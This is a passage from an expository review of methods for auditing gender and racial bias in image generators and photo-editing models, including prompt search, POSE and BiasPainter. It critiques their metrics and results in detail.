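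A language model, Mistral 7B, writes the prompt a word or part of a word at a time. At each step, the software tries many continuations and keeps those with the highest score:

$$J(s) = \log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(a \mid s, z_i)\right)$$

$P(s)$ is the probability that the language model gives to the prompt $s$, and including it keeps the text readable. $P(a \mid s, z_i)$ is the probability of the target gender $a$ when the image model starts from noise $z_i$. A small classifier estimates this second probability from the image model's internal activity, before the picture is finished. The researchers averaged over $K = 10$ noise samples, and $\lambda$ sets how much the skew counts compared with readability. One prompt took about 2.4 minutes on a high-end chip. Outsiders cannot use this search on a closed product because it needs access to the model's internal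 activity.

The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions that earlier researchers had adjusted for fairness. One had a fine-tuned text encoder, and the other used DiffLens, which changes the model's internal features during generation. For each source of prompts, the team removed any prompt that revealed the gender and generated ten new images from each remaining prompt. They labelled these images with a classifier not used in the search, so that a prompt could not score well just because of chance results during the search. The table gives the average share of images labelled as the target gender, using the search's stronger setting ($\lambda = 100$).

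| Target and source of prompts | Original | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men: written by people | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Men: language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Men: language model told to favour men | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Men: prompt search | 91% | 76% | 67% |
| Women: written by people | 47% | 51% | 69% |
| Women: language model | 27% | 36% | 56% |
| Women: language model told to favour women | 46% | 41% | 65% |
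| Women: prompt search | 66% | 42% | 71% |

The fine-tuned version looked balanced on the prompts written by people, but prompts from the search gave 76% men. A fairness adjustment that works for standard job titles may therefore fail when a prompt adds more detail. The search explains only part of this result, because a language model simply told to favour men reached 73%, a difference within the margin of error. The search made a clear difference when pushing DiffLens towards men and the original model towards women, but it could not push the fine-tuned version towards women at all.

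The results for race are weaker. With the original model, the search produced images in which 27% of people were Black, compared with 10% for human-written prompts. But in both adjusted versions, the human-written prompts produced more Black people than the search did. On Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the simple instruction also beat the search for both genders, though limited computing power forced the researchers to use one noise sample instead of ten.

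Individual prompts are often more informative than the averages. Plitsis and colleagues report that 58% of images of an "artist" showed men, and that adding "focusing intently" to the prompt raised this to 79%. The added phrase doesn't refer to gender, so the increase is good evidence of a hidden association. Other prompts are less convincing. One describes an engineer serving cake in a red dress with a pearl, and a model that shows a woman is arguably following the prompt. Another includes a doctor's commitment to "her patient's well-being", which suggests that the filter for prompts that reveal gender was imperfect. At the stronger setting, that filter removed 10% to 22% of the prompts in the gender tests.

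A search designed to find the worst prompts cannot estimate what ordinary users see. Neither the 76% men found for the fine-tuned version nor the 49% found with a list of job titles measures the share of men in everyday use. Estimating that share would require a sample of the prompts people actually write. Chinchure and colleagues drew some of their 100 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of 2.3 million user prompts, but they cut each one down to a short phrase. This removed much of the descriptive detail that Bias-Guided Prompt Search found to matter.

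The worst cases are still useful to developers as training data. In a preliminary experiment, Plitsis and colleagues trained a fine-tuned model further on the prompts they had found. A new search for prompts that favour men then reached only 47% men, compared with 71% for a model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary job prompts.

### Comparing the variety of images and text

The second method, *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025), searches for prompts that produce biased images, without needing a target such as "men". It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and alters them. A language model, Llama 3.1, writes 15 short prompts, and the software scores the images from each prompt for bias. The software then keeps the five prompts with the most biased images, has the language model write two variations on each, adds five new random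 prompts, and repeats the process.

To score a prompt, the method compares 15 images with 15 more specific descriptions of the same scene, also written by Llama. For "a photo of a doctor", these include a female doctor and a doctor in a busy emergency room. If the descriptions vary more than the images do, the method treats the difference as bias. Let $S_{ij}$ be the CLIP similarity between description $i$ and image $j$. The score is

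$$B = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\Big(Q\{\max_j S_{ij}\} + Q\{\max_i S_{ij}\}\Big)}{\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\, S_{ij}}$$

The first term in the brackets takes the best-matching image for each description, so it is low when the images leave out some of what Llama described. The second takes the best-matching description for each image, so it is low when the images show things that no description mentions. $Q$ picks the fourth lowest of the 15 values. Dividing by the average similarity makes different prompts comparable. A lower $B$ means more bias.

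Cohen and her co-authors tested the score on 40 professions, using descriptions that combined genders and races. Its ranking of the professions correlated at 0.72 with the gender imbalance in each profession's US workforce, compared with 0.68 for the method from "Stable Bias" and 0.64 for OpenBias. With only 40 professions, differences this small could easily be chance, and the new score's correlation fell to 0.63 and 0.62 when two other encoders replaced CLIP.

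The user study gives better support. In each of 40 questions, 30 people compared the images from a mined prompt with those from a random one and chose the less biased set. The majority chose the mined prompt's images as less biased in only four questions, and the size of the preference correlated with the difference in scores (0.71). The search therefore finds images that people see as unusually repetitive, but not necessarily images that harm anyone.

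Many of the mined prompts do seem harmless. FLUX.1 Schnell always showed a playing dog on grass, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up. When the researchers had Gemini 3 sort the missing concepts into categories, setting was the most common, followed by nature. When they restricted the descriptions to gender, race and age, they found that FLUX.1 Schnell showed only male scientists, so the method can find social biases if someone asks for them.

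The open-ended score can fail to reflect a social bias even when the descriptions include it. Only one of Llama's 15 descriptions of a doctor mentions a woman. If none of the images shows a woman, that description may have the lowest match, but the score uses only the fourth lowest. A complete absence of women therefore affects the score little more than the absence of an emergency room does.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 ranked as the least biased model, followed by versions 2.1 and 3, with FLUX.1 Schnell last. Stable Diffusion 3's lower ranking than the earlier versions is compatible with its progress towards workforce shares, because a model can show more women while giving every picture the same background.

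Chinchure and colleagues distinguish social biases from harmless patterns, which they call "incidental correlations", though TIBET scores both in the same way. The difference is not always obvious from the picture. They found that chefs in Africa might appear outdoors, unlike chefs elsewhere. This resembles the earlier case of the African man whose mansion kept appearing as a simple building, though it could pass for a difference in scenery.

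### Models that audit other models

All four methods use language models to decide what to look for, and these models have biases of their own. The table above contains some evidence of this. Mistral's ordinary prompts produced 69% men in Stable Diffusion 1.5, while human-written ones produced 53%, probably because Mistral's included more jobs that the image model associates with men. The human-written prompts mixed these with jobs it associates with women, so their near balance hid large skews in individual jobs. Both figures therefore depend on which jobs the prompts name as well as on the image model.

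In *MineTheGap*, Llama also supplies the baseline. It listed "a massive monument in the rain" and "a futuristic cityscape in artificial light" as variations on "a landmark in daylight". An image model that correctly showed only daylight would match these variations poorly and could score as more biased. Llama's list of doctors never mentions race or age, so showing only young white doctors would not worsen a model's score. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may be biased, and hope that better models will reduce the problem.

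The models that examine the images add further errors. For the prompt "The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it", OpenBias asked about the person's gender and age, but the images showed no person whose gender or age could be judged. *MineTheGap* avoids such questions but relies on CLIP, which did badly in TIBET's user study. *MineTheGap* argues that CLIP works better when it compares an image with explicit alternatives, such as "a female doctor". Its user study partly supports this, though the study tested overall variety more than particular social biases.

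Developers also test automated auditors on benchmarks that suit their own methods. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports 91.6% accuracy for its own detector and 31.1% for OpenBias on images that human annotators had selected for containing known biases. The test included details such as "spiky hair" and "sleeve tattoo", which OpenBias was not designed to detect. The gap shows how much the choice of auditor can affect the result, but not which auditor would do better on the images people ordinarily generate.

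A small check by hand can catch some of these errors. To test whether a fairness adjustment had worked, Chinchure and colleagues had one person label the gender in all 48 images for each occupation, before and after the adjustment. The counts agreed with the fall in bias that TIBET had measured. This check was feasible because the question was narrow and the categories were familiar. Checking every axis that a language model might propose would take far more work, which is why the researchers had automated the audit.

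## How a requested person is shown: the POSE audit and tests of photo editing

If a user asks for a woman firefighter and the model generates one, counting men and women in the images won't reveal bias. But the picture may show her smiling at the camera, while the same request for a man shows him using the hose. This is depiction bias, which Kay and his co-authors had noticed in image search when "construction worker" returned women in skimpy costumes. It matters most to people who name the gender to avoid a stereotype, such as a recruiter who wants a woman engineer on a poster. Photo editing raises a related problem, because the model may change more about a real person in the user's photo than the user asked for.

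### Smiles, head tilts and face size

The first audits of depiction bias in image generators often measured a few facial cues that researchers had chosen in advance. In *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023), Sun and colleagues examined 15,300 DALL·E 2 images of 153 occupations. Women smiled and pointed their heads down more often than men, especially in jobs held mostly by women, and the bias was stronger than in Google Images. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) found that women also smiled more in pictures from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and that men looked older. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which tested DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, 72.9% of the 192 women smiled, compared with 29.5% of the 410 men.

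An audit that infers gender from the finished picture, as Sun and colleagues did, can confuse a person's gender with how the person is portrayed. If the labelling method tends to classify smiling faces as women, the audit will find a link between gender and smiling even in pictures from an unbiased model.

Weinmann and colleagues avoided this problem by naming the gender in the prompt for 768 of their 1,344 images. They asked DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6.1 for portrait photographs of a man or a woman, in two rounds four weeks apart. They had preregistered a plan to count smiles, but the count was useless because smiling barely varied within each model. Everyone smiled in DALL·E 3's pictures, as did 97% of people in Stable Diffusion's, but only two people smiled in Midjourney's.

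The researchers therefore measured the curve of the lips in the smiling pictures. It averaged 16.6 degrees for women and 14.0 for men. They chose this measure after seeing the pictures, so the result is less secure than a preregistered one. But the difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

Two other cues also differed overall. Men's faces filled 13% of the image on average and women's 10%, and women tilted their heads sideways by 7.7 degrees, compared with 5.6 for men. But Stable Diffusion showed no gap in face size, and Midjourney showed no significant gap in head tilt. An auditor who checked only one cue on one platform could easily have concluded that there was no bias. These cues also don't measure whether a woman is shown doing her job.

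### How POSE compares a man and a woman

*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) takes its list of cues from the images themselves. The audit covers 20 occupations, from electricians (2.9% women in the United States) to hairdressers (92.1%), and four openly available generators: Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ.

For each occupation, the researchers first generated 50 same-seed pairs of images from prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". They also generated 50 photographs of a man and 50 of a woman from prompts that named no occupation.

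Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then described each picture under eight headings: activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, clothing, grooming and objects. Its instructions were to write "the person" and not to mention gender, age, race, attractiveness or competence. Without this rule, Gemini might describe the same expression as confident on a man and friendly on a woman. The person's gender is still visible in the picture, so the rule reduces this risk but does not remove it.

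Software grouped similar phrases into 533 to 599 visual concepts per generator, such as holding a tool or looking at the camera. The researchers fixed this list before comparing men with women, so that the gaps could not influence which concepts they chose. Gemini then went back over the pictures and marked each concept as present or absent. The measure of bias leaves out hair length, facial hair and make-up, because a picture needs some cues like these to show the gender the user asked for.

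The last step separates what the occupation adds from how the model depicts women in general. For each concept, let $W$ be the percentage of women who show it and $M$ the percentage of men. The role-specific gap is

$$(W_{\text{job}} - M_{\text{job}}) - (W_{\text{plain}} - M_{\text{plain}})$$

The table works this out with invented numbers for chefs.

| Concept | Women chefs | Men chefs | Women, no job | Men, no job | Role-specific gap |
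|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 60% | 20% | 90% | 80% | +30 |
| Smiling | 70% | 35% | 75% | 40% | 0 |
| Bare shoulders | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% | −60 |

In this example, women chefs face the camera 40 percentage points more often than men chefs. The gap is already 10 points in plain portraits, where no job is specified, so the job adds 30. Women chefs also smile 35 points more often, but the gap is the same in plain portraits, so the job adds nothing. The gap in bare shoulders disappears once everyone wears a chef's jacket. The real generators behaved much like this last row, with a gap of about 60 points in plain portraits that disappeared when people were shown in work clothes.

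### Men at work, women posing

All four generators showed women less often than men performing a task or looking down at their work, and more often idle, posing or framed as if for a portrait. Men more often had the tools of the job, such as a hose, mop or gavel. In 18 of the 20 occupations, PixArt-Σ tended to show men at work more than women. The gap tended to be larger in occupations with fewer women, though this correlation was not significant for PixArt-Σ.

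The generators differed in which occupations had the largest gaps. Rankings of the 20 occupations by gap size correlated only weakly between generators, at 0.04 to 0.45, so an audit of one model is a poor guide to which occupations will have the largest gaps in another.

The size of the measured gap also depends on which model labels the images. In a sample from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Gemini's labels showed women performing a task 6 percentage points less often than men. Labels from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, based on the same questions and images, showed a gap of 19 points. The two sets of labels agreed on the direction of every main gap, but no person labelled the images, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate. The image pairs printed in the paper look far more extreme than either figure suggests because the researchers chose the pairs with the largest gaps.

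Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the posture gap comes from the role, since it is absent from plain portraits. But it is absent partly by definition, because a portrait prompt gives nobody a task, so men and women cannot differ in how often they perform one. A better comparison would give both an activity unrelated to work, such as walking a dog. If women still posed while men walked the dog, the occupation could not be the whole cause.

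The most consistent difference was in age, which no prompt mentioned. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator. In three generators, the age gap was wider in better-paid jobs, such as lawyer and doctor. A classifier estimated the ages, and its estimates for women may be slightly lower than people's would be. That could explain a gap of two years but is unlikely to explain one of nine, and it would not obviously explain why the gap was wider in better-paid jobs.

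### Averaging the two prompts

The researchers then looked for when the pictures diverge during denoising. The difference in layout between the man's picture and the woman's reached 80% of its final size after about 11 or 12% of the steps in three generators, and after about 25% in PixArt-Σ. The researchers summarise this in the paper's main text as the first 10 to 20%.

A remedy therefore has to act early, but borrowing the man's layout does not work well. When a prompt for one gender controlled the early steps and a prompt for the other controlled the rest, three of the generators showed the second prompt's gender in only 50% to 81% of images. PixArt-Σ, where gender takes shape later, always showed it.

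The team's solution, Early Attribute Marginalization, follows the average of both prompts at first. If $v(\text{man})$ and $v(\text{woman})$ are the network's predictions for the two prompts, and $K$ is the step at which the method switches, then

$$v_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v_i(\text{man}) + v_i(\text{woman})\big) & \text{if } i \le K \\ v_i(\text{requested gender}) & \text{if } i > K \end{cases}$$

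In idealised form, averaging the predictions favours layouts that are likely under both prompts. Each layout's weight is the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two prompts. Suppose a model shows men working in 80% of pictures and women working in 40%, and posing in the rest. Working gets a weight of √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.57 and posing gets √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.35. Both genders would then be shown working in 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.35), or about 62%, of the pictures.

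The method needs no training and takes about 1.2 times as much computation as ordinary generation. The table gives two measures of its effect on 1,000 new pairs per generator. The depiction score measures how much more closely the woman in a pair matches that generator's usual depiction of women than the man does. It covers posture, gaze, framing, activity and objects, and 0 means no difference.

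| Generator | Depiction score before | Depiction score after | Role-specific gap left | Requested gender kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 38% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 0.12 | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 40% | 100.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of 79% to 97%, comes from the depiction score. Opposite differences cancel in this score, so it can approach zero while large differences remain. For example, an earlier remedy called Fair Diffusion cut the score to 0.02 on Stable Diffusion 2.0, but partly by reversing roles. In one pair, the woman mopped while the man stood idle. The total role-specific gap, which ignores the direction of each difference, rose to 129% of its original size.

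By that stricter measure, averaging removed 58% to 72% of the gap. The true reduction is probably larger, because chance differences between pictures keep the measured gap above zero even when there is no bias. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the remaining gap was within the range expected by chance. On the other three generators, it exceeded the typical chance level by 11 to 20 percentage points. The method therefore seems to remove most of the structural gap, though less than the headline result suggests.

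The gap narrowed partly because the images showed men performing a task 2.2 to 5.8 points less often than before. They showed women performing one 3.4 to 10.2 points more often. A user who asks for a man repairing an engine could reasonably consider the picture worse if he isn't repairing it.

Expression, clothing and jewellery take shape later in denoising, so intervening early affects them much less. The gap in these features fell by only 13% to 28%, and the age gap by 29% to 40%. Women wore jewellery slightly more often than before. The method also changed the person's perceived skin tone in about half of the pairs. This may only be because a different early layout produces a different-looking person, but a developer would have to check that reducing a gender bias did not create a racial one.

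### BiasPainter and the original photo as a baseline

Changes to skin tone are more serious when the person is real. In *New Job, New Gender?*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) used a tool called BiasPainter to test photo editing. They reasoned that an edit that does not mention race, gender or age should not change any of them. The original photo is the baseline, so the auditor does not have to choose between equal shares and labour statistics.

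The researchers started with 54 photos, three for each combination of two genders, three racial groups and three age groups. Six models each edited every photo with 228 prompts about jobs, objects, activities and personality traits, producing 12,312 edited pictures per model. Software compared each result with the original. A change from man to woman counted as +1, a change from woman to man as −1, and no change as 0. The researchers also scored changes in estimated age and skin brightness, and averaged the scores for each prompt word.

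"Nurse", "secretary" and "receptionist" tended to turn men into women, while "CEO", "president" and "pilot" turned women into men. Not every result fitted a familiar stereotype, since "brave" was among the words that most often turned men into women in two versions of Stable Diffusion.

The scores are hard to interpret. Half of the photos already showed women, so even if "nurse" turned every man into a woman, the overall average would be 0.5, but Wang and colleagues report a score of 1.0 for "nurse" in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The extreme gender scores they list are all multiples of one ninth, so they may come from nine photos of one gender instead of all 54. The direction of the effect is plausible for words such as "nurse" that scored highly in several models, but a score from nine photos is a weak basis for ranking words.

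The results for race are weaker still, because BiasPainter uses skin brightness as a stand-in for race and does not correct for lighting. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, "astronomer" was among the words that darkened skin most and "gardener" among those that lightened it most, which could be due to the lighting of a night sky and a sunny garden. In a human check, the tool was right 90.8% of the time, but the annotators judged only whether skin had become lighter or darker, and the check excluded borderline cases.

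Adding an instruction to keep the person's gender, race and age reduced the average score for the most biased job words from 0.98 to 0.40 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.90 to 0.79 in version 2.1. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because the researchers retested only the words with the most extreme scores.

BiasPainter also does not check whether the model carried out the edit. A model that returned every photo unchanged would get a perfect score.

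### Skin lightening in portraits

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (February 2026), Seo, Hong and colleagues measured both problems. They call a missing or barely visible edit "soft erasure" and an unrequested change towards a stereotype "stereotype replacement". They used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Three open editing models applied 20 prompts to each portrait, producing 5,040 edits. Ten prompts described roles, such as a senior executive or a cleaner, and ten described situations, such as using a wheelchair or receiving free meals. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

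Two AI models, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, rated the edits. They marked the skin as lighter in 72% to 75% of the edits of Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian portraits and 44% for white portraits. They marked the person's race as changed in 14% of the edits of Indian portraits and 1% for white portraits.

The high rate for white portraits suggests that part of the lightening has little to do with race. The editors may give everyone brighter studio lighting. The difference of about 30 percentage points between groups is therefore better evidence of bias than the 72% to 75% rate itself. That comparison is also imperfect, because light skin has less room to become lighter.

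Human raters saw less lightening than the AI judges did. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change, the AI judges gave 500 of the edits average scores of 3.46 to 3.64, depending on the editor. Human raters gave the same edits 3.18 to 3.22, about a third as much lightening. The 72% to 75% figure may also include many slight changes, because the researchers usually averaged the two judges' scores and counted anything above 3 as lightening. An edit could therefore count even if only one judge noticed a small change. The human ratings still differed significantly between racial groups, which supports the finding of unequal treatment but not its apparent size. Each racial group also had only 12 portraits, however many times the models edited them.

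Seo and colleagues then tried adding a description of the person's skin tone, facial structure, hair and other visible features to the prompt. On FLUX.2-dev, they report that the race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian ones and 0.06 for white ones. These reductions are too large for the baseline. FLUX.2-dev's average score was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62, but the reductions for the seven groups average 0.87. The descriptions may well help, since human raters also saw less change with them, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The descriptions also made the models carry out the requested edits less fully, and writing them is extra work for the users whose faces the models are most likely to alter.

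### A million edits that seem to disagree

A much larger study in August 2026 seemed more reassuring. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) examined about a million images from six models, including Google's Nano Banana and FLUX.1 Kontext Pro. They asked for four edits in a row to each celebrity photo, changing hair, hats, glasses or head position. Most models carried out these edits about equally well for men and women and for people with light and dark skin.

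The models did differ in how often they made unrequested changes, which the researchers call overedits. For example, a model asked for a bob cut might also turn the hair brown. On average, the models made about 25 overedits per 100 instructions, with more for men than women and more for older people than younger ones. Dark-skinned men usually had the most overedits. In mixed sequences of edits, FLUX.1 Kontext Pro made 41 overedits per 100 instructions for dark-skinned men and 24 for light-skinned men.

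The two studies therefore agree that editors make more unrequested changes to some groups than to others. They disagree mainly about skin, and much of this disagreement comes from how they measured changes. To count overedits, Nair and colleagues had Gemini track eight attributes: hair colour, hairstyle, hair type, beard, moustache, hat, glasses and head position. Skin tone is not on the list, so a model could lighten every face without adding to the count. A separate measure used face recognition to check whether the person still looked like the same celebrity. It may also miss skin lightening, because face recognition has to match photos of one person taken in different light.

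The finding that models carry out edits about equally well for each group also relies on an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the February study, AI judges rated edits as more successful than people did. If Gemini 2.5 Flash also counts some failed edits as successful, its ratings could hide differences in how often edits fail for each group.

The measures are probably only part of the explanation, because the two teams also asked for very different edits. An edit such as "Make the person's hair red" leaves most of the picture unchanged. A prompt to present someone as a senior executive can lead the model to redraw the clothes, setting and lighting, and to draw on whatever it associates with executives. The teams also used different faces. The models may have been trained on many photos of the celebrities, which could help them preserve those faces better than a stranger's.

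The August results on skin tone are also less certain than the large number of images makes them look, because the photos show only 68 celebrities, including 16 dark-skinned men and 15 dark-skinned women. Gemini's labels for the eight attributes matched human annotations about 80% of the time. If it misreads beards or hair more often on dark-skinned men, some of the extra overedits counted for them may be labelling errors.

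Nair and colleagues released their images, so another team could settle part of the disagreement by measuring skin colour before and after each edit, without generating new images. If faces became lighter when the user had asked only for glasses, the associations of job titles could not be the cause. If skin colour did not change, role prompts would be a more likely cause of the lightening in the February study, although the different models and faces could also play a part.
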